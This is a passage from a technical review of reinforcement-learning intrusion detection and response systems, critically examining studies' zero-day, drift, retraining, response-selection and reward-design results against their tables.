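The researchers also tried adding an anomaly score, which measured how poorly a network trained only on benign traffic could reconstruct each flow. Both versions caught 79 attacks, the same number as the naive DQN. Rushendra and colleagues suggest that the larger state made learning harder.

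### Attacks left out of training

For the zero-day test, Rushendra and colleagues removed one type of attack from the training data, trained the model on the rest and tested it on the missing type. They repeated this for four types:

| Attack left out | Recall on that attack | False positive rate in the matching test on known attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Web password guessing | 79.38% | 71.35% |
| Cross-site scripting (XSS) | 100% | 73.13% |
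| SQL injection | 97.70% | 72.65% |
| Infiltration | 0.01% | 0% |

Password guessing, XSS (planting hostile code in a web page) and SQL injection (slipping commands to a database through a web form) are all attacks on web applications, so training on two of them may well help the detector recognize the third. Infiltration, in which an intruder moves through a network from the inside, is less like the others, and the detector missed almost all of it.

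The high scores are also hard to interpret without a false positive rate. Each zero-day test set contained only attacks, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. In the matching tests on known attacks, which included benign traffic, the detectors for the three web attacks flagged over 70% of benign flows. If the same models produced both sets of results, as the procedure implies, the 79.38% for password guessing is only eight points above that model's false positive rate.

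Rushendra and colleagues say the models achieved these results with low false positive rates, but their table contradicts this. They also list their system's zero-day recall as about 91%, although the average over the four attack types is 69%. Even that average would be little help to someone facing an attack the system detects poorly, such as infiltration.

Bastian and Kul's DQN-IDS handles unfamiliar attacks differently. Its agent receives measures of a classifier's confidence, such as the gap between its two most likely labels, and learns to separate known from unknown traffic. This suits attacks that the classifier labels with low confidence, but it would help less with those it confidently labels as benign.

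### Drift tests with a fixed policy

Rushendra and colleagues describe their system as "fully adaptive", with an online policy. In their drift tests, however, they kept the policy fixed and checked whether its performance held up over successive windows of traffic.

In the paper's "real drift" test, recall ranged from 89.36% to 91.99% across four windows, compared with 91.40% on the standard test. ARMF ranged from 1,011 to 1,471, compared with 1,031. The paper concludes that the detector is robust to changing traffic.

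The four windows in this test probably contain much the same benign traffic as the standard test set, with different numbers of attacks mixed in. The researchers describe the data as an unseen later portion of the traffic, but the windows add up to exactly the same number of flows as the standard test set, and the detector raised 2,611 false alarms on them, compared with 2,612 on the standard test. The share of attacks in each window is also very close to a round number (0.007%, 0.05%, 0.03% and 0.01%).

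Changing the number of attacks is a weak test of drift. Recall depends only on how the detector classifies attacks, so adding more attacks of the same kinds should leave it roughly unchanged. Precision did change, rising from 6% in the window with the fewest attacks to 31% in the one with the most, as expected from Axelsson's base-rate argument.

The detector did much worse in the other drift test, which used synthetic changes. Recall stayed between 95.74% and 98%, but ARMF rose to about 137,000, so the detector flagged roughly one flow in seven. It raised 142 times as many false alarms as in the standard test, even though these windows had the same total numbers of flows and attacks.

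Rushendra and colleagues attribute the flood of alerts to a mismatch between the training and test data, with attacks about 21 times as common in training. But the standard test had the same mismatch and didn't produce a flood of alerts. Either the synthetic changes badly disrupted the policy or something else differed between the two runs. The drift tests also didn't include a supervised model, so they can't show that a DQN copes better than a classifier.

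This study offers some evidence of generalisation between related web attacks, though the number of false alarms that came with it is unknown. It didn't test the other two kinds of adaptability, retraining and learning in service.

### One agent for each type of attack

Tellache and colleagues designed their detector so that people could update it in parts. Each first-level DQN agent specialises in one type of attack. Every agent receives the same features and assigns one of three labels: its own attack type, another attack, or normal traffic. A "decider" agent then uses their Q-values to make the final classification. With 14 types of attack, the decider receives 42 Q-values.

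This division of work is partly a way to handle rare attacks. A first-level agent gains k points for correctly classifying a record of its own attack type and loses k points for missing one, where k is more than 1. It also loses k points if it wrongly labels another record as that type. Its other decisions earn or lose one point. If k were 10, an agent that specialised in SQL injection would lose as much from missing one injection as from mislabelling ten port scans as normal.

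The researchers also changed the loss function so that the first-level agents give more weight to their own attack types and the decider gives more weight to rare classes. They set the discount factor to 0.01 because consecutive records are unrelated, which is also why agents trained on datasets resemble classifiers.

On CIC-IDS-2017, a dataset of recorded traffic, Tellache and colleagues reported 99% accuracy and a weighted average recall of 99%. The common attacks dominate both figures. Results on rarer types were much less impressive:

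| Attack type | Test records | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port scan | 31,761 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Bot | 391 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| XSS | 130 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| Infiltration | 7 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| SQL injection | 4 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

The detector found two of the four SQL injections and wrongly labelled more than 100 other records as SQL injections. The weighting therefore seems to have raised recall on some rare attacks but lowered precision. Precision would probably be even lower on a real network, because the researchers discarded more than two-thirds of the benign traffic to balance the data.

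To add a new type of attack, an operator would train one more first-level agent and then retrain the decider, without changing the other agents. The design is sensible, but Tellache and colleagues didn't test it. Their experiment updated existing agents.

They grouped the attacks into broader categories and trained the system without two of the attacks, XSS and slowloris (a denial-of-service attack that ties up a server with very slow requests). They then retrained the denial-of-service agent, the web attack agent and the decider for 20 episodes, compared with the 300 listed in their training settings. The new training data combined the old training set with 80% of the records of the two missing attacks, and they tested on the remaining 20%.

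Recall on slowloris rose from 0.33 to 0.98. Recall on XSS rose only from 0.91 to 0.92, because the detector already recognised most XSS from its resemblance to other web attacks. The overall false positive rate fell from 0.71% to 0.35%, but recall on web attacks as a group also fell, from 0.91 to 0.88.

The scores before retraining show that the detector generalised well to XSS but poorly to slowloris. The improvement afterwards is evidence that the detector can be retrained with little computing time. People still had to keep the old data and label the new attacks, however. The 80% of slowloris records used for retraining came to more than 4,600 labelled examples, which an organisation would not have on the first day of a new kind of attack. No conventional network was retrained in the same way, so the experiment doesn't show that DQNs are easier to update.

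### How quickly detectors decay

A better test of drift needs traffic from several years. For *Reinforcement Learning for Intrusion Detection* (2022), dos Santos, Viegas and colleagues built a dataset of more than seven billion flows, recorded for 15 minutes each day between 2016 and 2019 on a link between Japan and the United States. Automatic anomaly detectors supplied the labels, which the researchers acknowledge are prone to error.

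Researchers trained four conventional detectors on data from January 2016 and ran them on the following four years without updates. Random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, held up fairly well at first. During 2016, its false positive rate averaged 7.5 percentage points above its level in training, and its false negative rate (the share of attacks missed) averaged 0.9 points above. From 2017 to 2019, the false positive rate averaged 38.3 points above its training level and the false negative rate 35.3 points above. The decline began at roughly the same time as one type of scan became much more common and denial-of-service attacks became rarer.

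The researchers' own detector uses a version of Q-learning with a neural network. When it labels a flow correctly, its reward is its confidence in that label. When it is wrong, the reward is 1 minus its confidence, so a confident mistake earns least. With only two labels, the reward in both cases equals the probability that the agent assigned to the correct label. They expected this reward to produce a model that lasts longer than one trained only for accuracy.

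| Detector | Updates | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | None | 35.1% | 36.0% |
| Random forest | Every six months, with a month of data | 16.5% | 23.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | None | 16.4% | 23.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | Every six months, with a week of data | 14.5% | 10.0% |

Averaged over the four years, the reinforcement learner without updates did about as well as a random forest updated twice a year. Updates more than halved its average rate of missed attacks. Each update started from the old network and needed on average 21% as many training passes as starting from scratch. In the second half of 2016, for example, an update took 970 passes, compared with 4,610 from scratch.

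How often a detector needed updating depended on the method and the period. Dos Santos and colleagues concluded that conventional detectors need an update every few days or weeks to be reliable. They found that their agent was more accurate with two years between updates than conventional detectors were with one month. Updating conventional detectors every six months worked much better in 2016 and 2017 than in the next two years, when attacks rose from about 6% of traffic to about 24%.

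This is the best evidence here for a detector that stays effective over time and takes few resources to retrain. It is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning is the cause, because ordinary classifiers also learn to assign a high probability to the correct label, and an ordinary neural network can also start from its old weights. A fairer comparison would have trained the same network as a classifier and updated it on the same week of data.

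Even the updated agent was far from ready for use without supervision. Its false positive rate of 14.5% would produce 145,000 false alerts for every million benign flows. Dos Santos and colleagues acknowledge that the error rates could still prevent deployment, and suggest grouping alerts from the same source.

### Where the reward comes from in service

None of these detectors learned while in service. On a live network, there is no reward until the traffic is labelled, and dos Santos and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may not arrive in time. They therefore train on stored traffic that people or other tools have already labelled.

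Labelling is slow and uncertain. Dos Santos and colleagues estimate that collecting data, labelling it and retraining a model can take weeks or months of expert help. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) notes that even experts can struggle to identify a piece of traffic, and that different detectors may give contradictory results. Labels from another organisation are only a partial substitute, because the same attack can produce different traffic on different networks.

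Feedback is also uneven, because analysts may investigate and label an alert, but nobody checks traffic that didn't raise one. A missed attack therefore brings no penalty unless the damage is discovered later. An agent that learned only from investigated alerts would be corrected for false alarms far more often than for missed attacks, and could gradually come to raise too few alerts.

Reviewing a random sample of unflagged traffic would fix this in principle, but missed attacks are too rare for it to work well. Rushendra and colleagues' best agent missed 16 attacks among about 2.7 million flows that it labelled benign, so a reviewer choosing at random would have to check roughly 168,000 flows for each missed attack found. McFadden and colleagues' "reject" action uses reviewers' time better because the agent sends them the cases it is most likely to get wrong, but an attack that the agent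 confidently labels benign would still get through.

Some designs are meant to work without people labelling the traffic. A detector can use its own predictions as labels, but then it may train on its own mistakes. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026) cites a malware detector that got worse as unverified labels of this kind entered its retraining data. *Green Deep Reinforcement Learning for IoT Edge Intrusion Detection* (2025) describes a reward that needs no true labels after deployment and a detector that scores how unusual the traffic is. A reward based on such a score would have the usual weaknesses of anomaly-based detection.

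Hossain, Turja and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Dataset based Zero-Day Intrusion Detection System by Integrating Siamese Network*, present an agent trained with PPO that adapts without labels or human intervention, and report that it detected 93.94% of zero-day attacks. However, their evaluation counts traffic as zero-day if it lies beyond a chosen distance from other traffic, so the high score shows agreement with that rule. The best of their distance measures scored 0.5048 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

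A detector can also learn only from benign traffic. *IDSForge* (2026) describes one that works without reinforcement learning and updates itself on each day's benign flows. After learning from one day without attacks, it reached an F1 of 97.55% on a test set with attacks from the whole week. Two rivals, retrained on all the labelled traffic up to the second day, reached 78.57% and 63.29%. This approach needs no examples of attacks, but someone still has to establish that the day's traffic was benign. If an intruder was already active, the detector would learn to accept the intrusion as normal.

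Any detector that keeps learning after deployment therefore still needs people to supply labels, even if its designers call it autonomous. Those labels affect only later decisions, so a correction that arrives a week after a wrong block does not help the user who lost access. Agents that act on a network can get some rewards much sooner, because a program can check within seconds whether a server still answers requests. That check would miss an intruder who copies data and leaves the server running.

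## An agent that chooses how to respond to an attack on a web shop

After an IDS raises an alert, somebody has to decide how to respond. Many systems offer only a fixed response to each type of attack. *irs-partition* (Cardellini, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2022) presents an open-source intrusion response system that instead uses DQNs to choose a response that suits the current state of the protected system. The paper demonstrates it on Online Boutique, a web shop that Google uses to show what its cloud software can do. The shop has 11 services for jobs such as displaying pages and storing customers' carts.

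Unlike the detectors trained on labelled traffic, these agents change the system they observe, so planning ahead is useful. For example, restarting a service may or may not remove an attacker, and the best next step depends on whether it did.

irs-partition relies on a separate IDS to report what is wrong. It has a model of the shop but none of the attacker, so it can respond to an unfamiliar attack as long as the IDS identifies the damage. Cardellini and colleagues acknowledge that its response to a known attack is less targeted than that of a system with a model of the attacker.

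### Turning the shop into a decision problem

An administrator describes each service with true-or-false state variables. Five variables for the front end, which serves the shop's pages, record whether it has started, whether it is running, whether the agent has restarted it, whether an attacker controls it, and whether the attacker has overwritten its shell (the program that runs typed commands). Other variables record facts about the data store, such as whether it requires a password and whether an attacker has altered the carts.

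Each action has a precondition, which must be true before the agent can take it, and a postcondition, which gives its effects and their probabilities. The administrator also assigns each action a time and a cost. These are some of the actions in the journal version of the paper:

| Action | Precondition | Effect | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start a service | It is not running | It runs | 300 | 100 |
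| Restart a service | It is running, an attacker controls it, and the agent hasn't restarted it before | Removes the attacker 75% of the time | 500 | 300 |
| Restore a service from a clean image | It is running and an attacker controls it, or its shell is corrupt | Removes the attacker and repairs the shell | 1,000 | 500 |
| Require a password for the data store | It is running without a password and is vulnerable | Closes its vulnerabilities | 1,000 | 1,000 |

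A termination function defines the shop as secure when its services are running, no attacker controls them, the shell and carts are intact, and the data store has no known vulnerabilities. A training episode ends when the shop is secure or the agent runs out of steps. Every action has a negative reward and success earns no bonus, so the agent does best by securing the shop with the smallest total penalty.

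The agent has to close the data store's vulnerabilities before restoring it. If it restores the data store first, the carts stay corrupt in the model, presumably because the attacker can alter them again. Requiring a password always closes the vulnerabilities. Two cheaper actions, restricting access and disabling dangerous commands, are meant to close them some of the time, although the published table lists the vulnerabilities as still "true" afterwards, probably by mistake.

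### Restart or restore?

The reward for an action that changes the state is

reward = −w_E · E/E_max − w_C · C/C_max

E is the time the action takes and C is its cost. E_max and C_max are the longest time and highest cost of any action. The weights w_E and w_C, each between 0 and 1, set how much time and cost matter. If an action changes nothing, the reward is −2.

Suppose an attacker controls the front end but hasn't touched its shell. Let both weights be 0.5. Both maxima are 1,000, because requiring a password has the highest time and the highest cost. The preprint, *An Intrusion Response System utilizing Deep Q-Networks and System Partitions* (2022), gives a restart a time of 200 and a cost of 300, so the two options cost:

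- Restart: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.25
- Restore: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

A restart fails 25% of the time, and the agent then has to restore the service because it can't restart it twice. Ignoring discounting, the average penalty for restarting first is 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.4375. This is less than the 0.75 penalty for restoring immediately, so the agent should restart first.

The journal version raises the restart time to 500. A restart then costs 0.40, and restarting first costs 0.5875 on average. The agent should still prefer to restart first, but by a smaller margin.

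If the attacker has also overwritten the shell, the agent should restore the service immediately, because a restart doesn't repair the shell. Restarting first and then restoring would incur a total penalty of 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, compared with 0.75 for restoring alone.

The discount factor γ determines whether the agent acts on this difference. With the preprint's figures, restarting first has a discounted cost of 0.25 + 0.75γ. At γ = 0.9 this is 0.925, so the agent restores the service immediately. At γ = 0.001 it is about 0.25, so the agent first tries a restart that can't solve the problem. A value close to zero suited the detectors that labelled unrelated records, but here it would lead to worse decisions whenever the shell was corrupt.

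### What the reward leaves out

The simulated attacker does nothing after the initial break-in. It doesn't steal more data or move to another machine, and a compromised service doesn't get worse while the agent works on it. The reward does penalize time, but at the same rate whether an intruder is copying customer records or the agent is only adding a password.

Correcting this omission could reverse the choice in the restart example. Suppose a failed restart gives the attacker time to do further harm of size H on the reward's scale. The average penalty for restarting first would then be 0.4375 + 0.25H, which exceeds 0.75 when H is above 1.25. With the journal's restart time, the threshold is 0.65. The harm from losing the customer database could easily be greater than that, but the agent would still restart first because its reward doesn't include H.

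The starting state in the preprint shows the same problem. The service is off and under the attacker's control. The agent can't respond to the compromise by restarting or restoring the service until it is running. Unless the shell is also corrupt, the agent's first step must therefore be to turn the compromised service back on. The reward includes the time and cost of starting the service but not the risk of putting an attacker back online.

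Only the fixed time and cost figures account for harm to customers. No state variable records how many people are shopping, so a restart has the same cost at 4 a.m. as during a sale. The configuration also gives an action the same cost for every service that can use it, so starting the front end, without which nobody can shop, has the same cost as starting the data store. An administrator could define separate actions with different costs, but would need to know the cost of each interruption.

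Other researchers have put more of these harms into the objective. Hammar and Stadler (2023), in *Scalable Learning of Intrusion Response through Recursive Decomposition*, maximise

the discounted sum of (η × service to clients − cost of intrusion)

The weight η sets how much service matters. The cost of intrusion includes a penalty for each compromised machine at every time step and a penalty for any defensive action. The objective therefore penalizes the agent more the longer an attacker stays, and also penalizes it for shutting down a useful machine.

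*From attack trees to timed stochastic games* (Caiazzi, Iannucci and colleagues, 2026) models an attacker who keeps acting while the defender works. In its example, which uses an exact solver and no neural network, a defender protects a web server and a database. The defender wins when disabling a proxy takes one second but loses when it takes four.

A small error in an estimated time can therefore change the outcome, and administrators have to supply these estimates. Caiazzi and colleagues note that two organisations with similar computers can have very different costs because their business goals differ. They chose the figures in their example only for illustration. The restart time in irs-partition more than doubled between the preprint and the journal version, so it also looks more like an illustration than a measurement.

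### Penalties and prohibitions

The DQN can choose actions whose preconditions are false. Cardellini and colleagues discourage these invalid actions with a reward of −2, which they describe as a technical requirement of their software library. With both weights at 0.5, the lowest reward for a valid action is −1. With both weights at 1, however, requiring a password would also have a reward of −2, so the penalty would no longer distinguish invalid actions from this valid one.

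A penalty discourages the agent from choosing an invalid action but does not stop it from doing so. In a state that the agent rarely met in training, the network might still give an invalid action the highest Q-value. The action would fail and leave the state unchanged, and because random exploration falls to zero during training, the agent could repeat it indefinitely while the attacker remained. A program could prevent this by checking the preconditions and removing invalid actions before the agent chooses.

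The distinction matters more when an action is possible but harmful. Suppose a shop's owner doesn't want the agent to take the payment service offline and sets a penalty of 2 for doing so. The agent will still do it if it expects to save more than 2 elsewhere. If an action has only a 10% chance of taking payments offline, the expected penalty is 0.2, so the agent will take that risk to save 0.21.

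A strict prohibition would prevent this trade-off, but it might also block the only action that could stop a serious attack. Prohibitions are therefore best kept for harms that only a person should be able to authorise, with penalties for harms that an owner is willing to weigh against other drawbacks. The preconditions in irs-partition are technical, such as not starting a service that is already running, and none protect customers. An administrator could add some that do, but the software would have to enforce them rather than just penalise violations. Researchers have also tried adding an operator's priorities after training.

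### Dividing the shop into partitions

Every additional true-or-false variable doubles the number of possible states. If each of the shop's 11 services had five such variables, each service would have 32 possible states, and the whole shop would have 2^55, or about 36 quadrillion.

irs-partition therefore divides the system into partitions, each containing all components of one type, and trains a separate DQN for each. Every agent sees only its own partition's variables and chooses only among that partition's actions. The agents can act at the same time, and the system is secure when every partition is.

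The main experiments cover two of the 11 partitions, with 16 variables in total. The front end has five of these variables, and the other partition, probably the data store, has 11. The combined system has 65,536 possible states, compared with 32 and 2,048 for the partitions separately.

Training took 173 seconds to reach a near-optimal total reward for the front end alone and 220 seconds for the whole two-partition system, only 27% longer despite 2,048 times as many states. These times don't show that partitioning saves much training time, because the paper reports no separate time for the second partition. Unless the two agents trained in parallel, their total training time could have exceeded 220 seconds.

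A trained network can choose an action in milliseconds, while carrying it out takes seconds or minutes, so the agent is fast enough. But the experiments measured only training time and total reward in a simulation, not whether the chosen responses would stop an attacker on a running copy of the shop.

Cardellini and colleagues guarantee near-optimal responses only if components in different partitions don't interact. Online Boutique doesn't meet this condition because its services constantly communicate. For example, one defensive action allows only approved services, such as the cart service, to access the data store. This won't keep out an attacker who controls the cart service. The data store's agent can't take this into account because the cart service's state belongs to another partition.

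Partitioning by type also does little for a service with many copies. The experiments seem to have used one copy of each service, but a busy shop might run ten copies of its front end. All ten would belong to one partition, with 50 variables and about a quadrillion possible states.

Hammar and Stadler divide their system more carefully. They first split it into workflows, groups of machines that together provide a service and don't depend on machines in other groups. Within a workflow, they represent the dependencies as a tree, and a machine's value depends on how many working machines are in its branch. They prove that the best responses for individual machines combine into a best response for the whole system, under assumptions that they say often hold in practice. irs-partition has no equivalent way to handle dependencies between its partitions.

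### Comparison with planning methods

The strongest evidence that DQNs can handle large response problems comes from an earlier study by some of the same researchers. *A Performance Evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Model-Based Intrusion Response* (Iannucci, Barba and colleagues, 2019) compared deep Q-learning with ordinary Q-learning and value iteration. Value iteration is a planning method that uses known transition probabilities to calculate the value of every state. It finds the optimal policy but has to store a value for each state.

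The simulated systems had four to seven services, each with five true-or-false attributes. Deep Q-learning came within 10% of the optimal reward after about 100 episodes. Ordinary Q-learning needed 10 to 1,000 times as many episodes, depending on the size of the system.

Memory was the main obstacle for the older methods. Value iteration used almost 100 GB for seven services, which have 35 attributes in total. An eighth service would have multiplied the number of states by 32 and required roughly 3 TB, far more than the machine's 256 GB. Ordinary Q-learning needed about 100 GB at 45 attributes, while deep Q-learning handled up to 750 attributes. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) also concludes that traditional planning methods don't scale to infrastructures of practical size.

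For systems with more than 35 attributes, the researchers had no value-iteration result to compare with, so they could tell that training had settled but not whether the policy was close to optimal. Training time also began to grow exponentially once deep Q-learning was using all 40 of the machine's processor cores.

The simulated problem was also easier than its size suggests. According to the action table, repairing one component had no effect on any other, so a program could have found the best repairs for one component and repeated them for the rest. There was also never a reason to restore a component, because both restoring and restarting removed an attacker with certainty, and restarting was faster and cheaper. irs-partition made this choice more realistic by giving restarts a 25% chance of failure.

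A simple rule might therefore have done as well as the DQN, but the researchers didn't test one. The same doubt applies to irs-partition at the size they tested, because they could calculate the optimal reward for the two-partition shop exactly, using value iteration. A DQN would only be necessary for a larger system, where the interactions between services would also matter more.

### Following a system that changes

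Shops add services and change their software, so a policy that suits the old system may not suit the new one. irs-partition is meant to handle this with transfer learning, in which a network starts from what it learned on an earlier task. An agent can train in the simulation and then use what it learned there in the live shop.

Cardellini and colleagues don't report how well this works on Online Boutique. They refer readers to *A hybrid model-free approach for the near-optimal intrusion response control*, in which Iannucci, Cardellini and colleagues (2020) developed the method for systems that change over time.

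If a restart became slower, the agent could keep its network and adjust its Q-values. Adding a second copy of the shop's front end would be harder to handle, because the partition would go from five variables to ten and the old network would have the wrong number of inputs.

Learning on a live system also requires exploration, which Caiazzi and colleagues warn could lead a fully trained agent to respond badly. Turning exploration off, as irs-partition does by the end of training, avoids that risk but makes it harder for the agent to discover that a different response now works better. The alternative is to retrain the agent in an updated simulation, but someone must first notice the change and describe it correctly.

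### Later response systems

Researchers have since tested a response agent on physical equipment. *Dispatching advanced and adaptive intrusion responses for IIoT-based systems* (Elicha and Lopez, 2025) presents EAIRS, which is built for networked industrial devices. Elicha and Lopez note that operators of such systems have avoided automated responses because a mistake could disrupt a critical process.

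EAIRS combines expert-written rules with a neural network trained by a form of Q-learning. The network handles alerts that the rules don't recognise, and it takes over when a rule's chosen action has failed repeatedly. To track failures, EAIRS gives each action a reputation score, which starts at 100 and falls when a device raises another alert soon after that action.

The neural network takes as input how far a device's processor use, memory use and traffic are from their usual levels. It chooses one of five responses: do nothing, limit outgoing traffic, limit traffic in both directions, disable password logins and freeze current sessions, or stop every process that isn't on an approved list.

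Its reward depends on whether another alert follows. If none does, the reward is 1 minus a penalty for how much the action disrupts the device. If another alert arrives, one version of the reward is the change in the device's health, on a scale from 0 to 1, minus the same penalty. An action with a penalty of 0.3 that raised health from 0.2 to 0.6 would earn 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. This rewards the agent for partial progress, which irs-partition's reward does only indirectly.

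Elicha and Lopez also multiply the reward by the importance of the device. This probably has less effect than they intended. Multiplying the rewards and penalties for every action by the same positive number doesn't change which action is best, so an agent with accurate Q-values would treat a vital controller the same way as a minor sensor in the same condition. To make the agent more cautious with vital equipment, the designers would have to raise the penalty for disruption relative to the reward for stopping an attack.

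The reward also counts the absence of alerts as success, although the IDS may simply have missed something. In the tests, the IDS missed the attacker's initial network scans and later exploration of a compromised device.

The researchers attacked a testbed that imitates an energy plant and includes industrial controllers and sensors:

| Attack | Time to first response | Time to recovery |
|---|---|---|
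| Guessing passwords | About 3 minutes in one run, 4 on average | The same |
| Downloading malicious software | About 0.5 minutes at best, 0.8 on average | The same |
| Sending stolen data out | About 0.5 minutes | About 7 minutes |

In the third attack, EAIRS first limited outgoing traffic and then traffic in both directions. The attacker noticed and changed the firewall settings back. In response, EAIRS disabled password logins and stopped all unapproved processes, and the device then began to recover. This is a more demanding test than irs-partition's simulation because the attacker reacted to the defence.

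It is less clear how much reinforcement learning contributed. The results don't separate the network's decisions from those of the rules, which can also escalate when an attack continues. Elicha and Lopez didn't test the rules alone or compare the two versions of the reward they designed. The response times include the time the IDS takes to detect the attack, so a faster network would probably make little difference.

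Some other recent systems have simpler rewards. *Q-Learning Approach Applied to Network Security* (Utic and Oyemaja, 2025) describes an agent that uses a table of Q-values to choose between allowing traffic, blocking it, reporting it to an administrator and sending it back for reclassification. The reward is 10 for blocking a denial-of-service attack and 3 for reporting it. The designers gave blocking the highest reward for every type of attack, so the agent learned to block them all and had no incentive to consult the administrator.

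*Multi-Objective and deep Q-Learning for countermeasure selection in 5G intrusion response systems* (Bozorgchenani, Manolakis and Lalas, 2026) keeps the reduction in risk separate from the disruption to service, so the weight on each is explicit. However, it measures disruption by how long the countermeasures take, which may be a poor guide to how many users lose their connection.

irs-partition also assumes that its agents know whether an attacker controls each service. In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) instead use PPO to train an agent that acts on traffic measurements, which reveal only part of the system's state. They found it effective against several types of attack on an emulated industrial system.

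## Agents that defend simulated networks, and what their rewards teach them

The simulated attacker in the web shop did nothing after the initial break-in, but many other studies train defenders against an attacker who keeps advancing through the network. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cyber System Defense under Dynamic Adversarial Uncertainties* (Dutta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2023), from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, reports an early comparison with such an attacker. The DQN won up to 95% of its simulated contests. The study is now mostly of historical interest, because the problem was very small and later researchers have studied much more closely how the reward shapes an agent's behaviour.

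### A DQN against attackers of different skill

Dutta and colleagues modelled an attack as seven stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The attacker might start by scanning the network or sending phishing emails, then run malicious code, hide from security software and collect data. To complete a stage, it has to succeed with one of the techniques listed for that stage, and there are 15 techniques across all stages. The attacker wins by reaching the last stage, where it steals data, encrypts it or shuts down a service. The defender wins if the attacker fails too many times and gives up.

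At each step, the defender can do nothing, remove every process linked to the last attack, or take one of 21 measures meant to block the next technique. The reward is

reward = bonus for winning − (chance that the attacker reaches the last stage × loss if it does) − cost of the action

The bonus equals the loss from a successful attack. The penalty for an action includes the legitimate processes it interrupts, so an agent that blocks everything loses reward.

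The researchers compared the DQN with PPO and two other actor-critic methods, A2C and A3C. Both train on several copies of the simulation at once, but A3C updates its policy without waiting for every copy to finish. The agents trained on 80% of the possible attack sequences, and the table gives the share of episodes they won on the other 20%:

| Attacker | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Failures before giving up | DQN | PPO | A2C | A3C |
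|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least skilled | 75% | 4 | 93.3% | 87.9% | 76.9% | 89.4% |
| Middle | 85% | 5 | 95.0% | 58.5% | 80.0% | 66.7% |
| Most skilled | 95% | 7 | 84.1% | 63.2% | 51.9% | 42.8% |

More skilled attackers were also harder to track. Alerts gave the attacker's correct position 85% of the time for the least skilled attacker and 65% of the time for the most skilled.

The 95% is therefore the share of test episodes in which the DQN made the middle attacker give up, not a detection rate or a share of real attacks stopped. The test sequences were new to the agent, but they used the same 15 techniques and the same simulator as in training. The DQN stopped 82% of the middle attacker's attempts by the third stage. It stopped another 13% between the fourth and sixth stages, when a real intruder might already have done damage.

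A weak attacker sometimes fails on its own. If it has to complete seven techniques and quits at its fourth failure, the least skilled attacker would lose about 22% of the time to a defender that did nothing. The middle attacker, which quits at its fifth failure, would lose less than 2% of the time, so almost all of the 95% probably came from the DQN's actions.

The DQN also learned fastest, converging within 10 batches of 200 episodes. A2C needed about 40 batches against the least skilled attacker and 200 batches against the most skilled. Dutta and colleagues suggest that actor-critic methods need more training data, so longer training might have narrowed the gap.

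The agent's state records only how far the attack has progressed, which gives 17 possible states. With 23 actions, that makes 391 Q-values, few enough to store in an ordinary table, so the study is weak evidence that this task needs a deep network. Planning ahead was still useful, since the researchers settled on a discount factor of 0.8.

### Cyber gyms with sparse and dense rewards

Dutta and colleagues built their own simulator and had not released it when they published. Most later researchers use shared cyber gyms. Bates (2025) counted at least 32 of them in *Less is more?*. Most, if not all, come with a dense reward, which attaches a penalty or incentive to many states and actions. A sparse reward depends on only one or two outcomes, such as whether the whole network is free of intruders.

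A dense reward gives an agent frequent feedback, which speeds up early learning. But the designer has to decide how many minutes of a compromised laptop are as bad as one unnecessary restart, and the agent will act on that weighting even if it was chosen arbitrarily. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) used two gyms to test whether agents do better when their rewards require fewer of these choices.

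Yawning Titan represents a network as machines joined by links. The researchers arranged between 2 and 50 machines in a line, with a fixed entry point for the attacker. The attacker strikes on 90% of its turns, and every strike succeeds. The defender can scan the network, restore a machine or, in the extended version, place a decoy.

MiniCAGE is a faster version of the second CAGE challenge, a public competition for autonomous defenders. It has 13 machines in three subnets, one each for users, the enterprise's main systems and operations. The attacker has some advance knowledge of the network and takes the shortest route to the operational server. The defender chooses among 145 combinations of action and target.

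The researchers tested five rewards:

| Reward | Yawning Titan, at each step | MiniCAGE, at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | +1 if no machine is compromised | +1 if no machine is compromised and the attacker is still in the user subnet |
| Sparse negative | −1 if every machine is compromised | −1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server |
| Sparse combined | Both of the above | Both of the above |
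| Dense negative | −1 for each compromised machine | Not tested |
| Complex dense | −1 for each compromised machine, plus penalties for actions, such as 0.5 for a restore | The gym's default reward |

For each reward and setting, they trained 25 PPO agents and 25 DQN agents from scratch, then tested each one for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.

### Compromises that disappear within a step

Comparing agents trained on different rewards requires a common measure, since a score of 80 under one reward may reflect worse defence than −500 under another. Bates and colleagues also wanted to detect compromises that the gyms miss. If the attacker takes over a machine and the defender restores it in the same step, a gym that checks the network only at the end of the step records no compromise.

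Their ground-truth score for each step is the number of compromised machines either partway through, after one side has moved, or at the end, whichever is larger. If three machines are compromised partway through and two at the end, the score is 3. Lower scores are better.

The difference can be large. In Yawning Titan, when the attacker moved first, PPO agents trained on the sparse positive reward earned a perfect 100 points per episode. Their average ground-truth score was 0.90, because the attacker took over a machine in about 90 of the 100 steps and the agent then restored it each time. No agent could have done better in that setting, but the perfect reward gives the false impression that the attacker never got in.

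The score is limited because it counts every compromised machine equally, whether it is a laptop or an operational server. It also depends on information that only a simulator has, so Bates and colleagues recommend it for testing and for designing rewards, not for use on a live network.

### Sparse rewards usually gave lower scores

These are the average ground-truth scores, with decoys available in both gyms:

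| Reward | Yawning Titan, PPO | Yawning Titan, DQN | MiniCAGE, PPO | MiniCAGE, DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | 2.69 | 1.48 | 1.29 | 1.48 |
| Sparse combined | 2.00 | 1.12 | 1.35 | 1.51 |
| Sparse negative | 10.29 | 5.98 | 2.77 | 2.75 |
| Dense negative | 6.29 | 3.80 | – | – |
| Complex dense | 6.21 | 5.44 | 1.41 | 1.57 |

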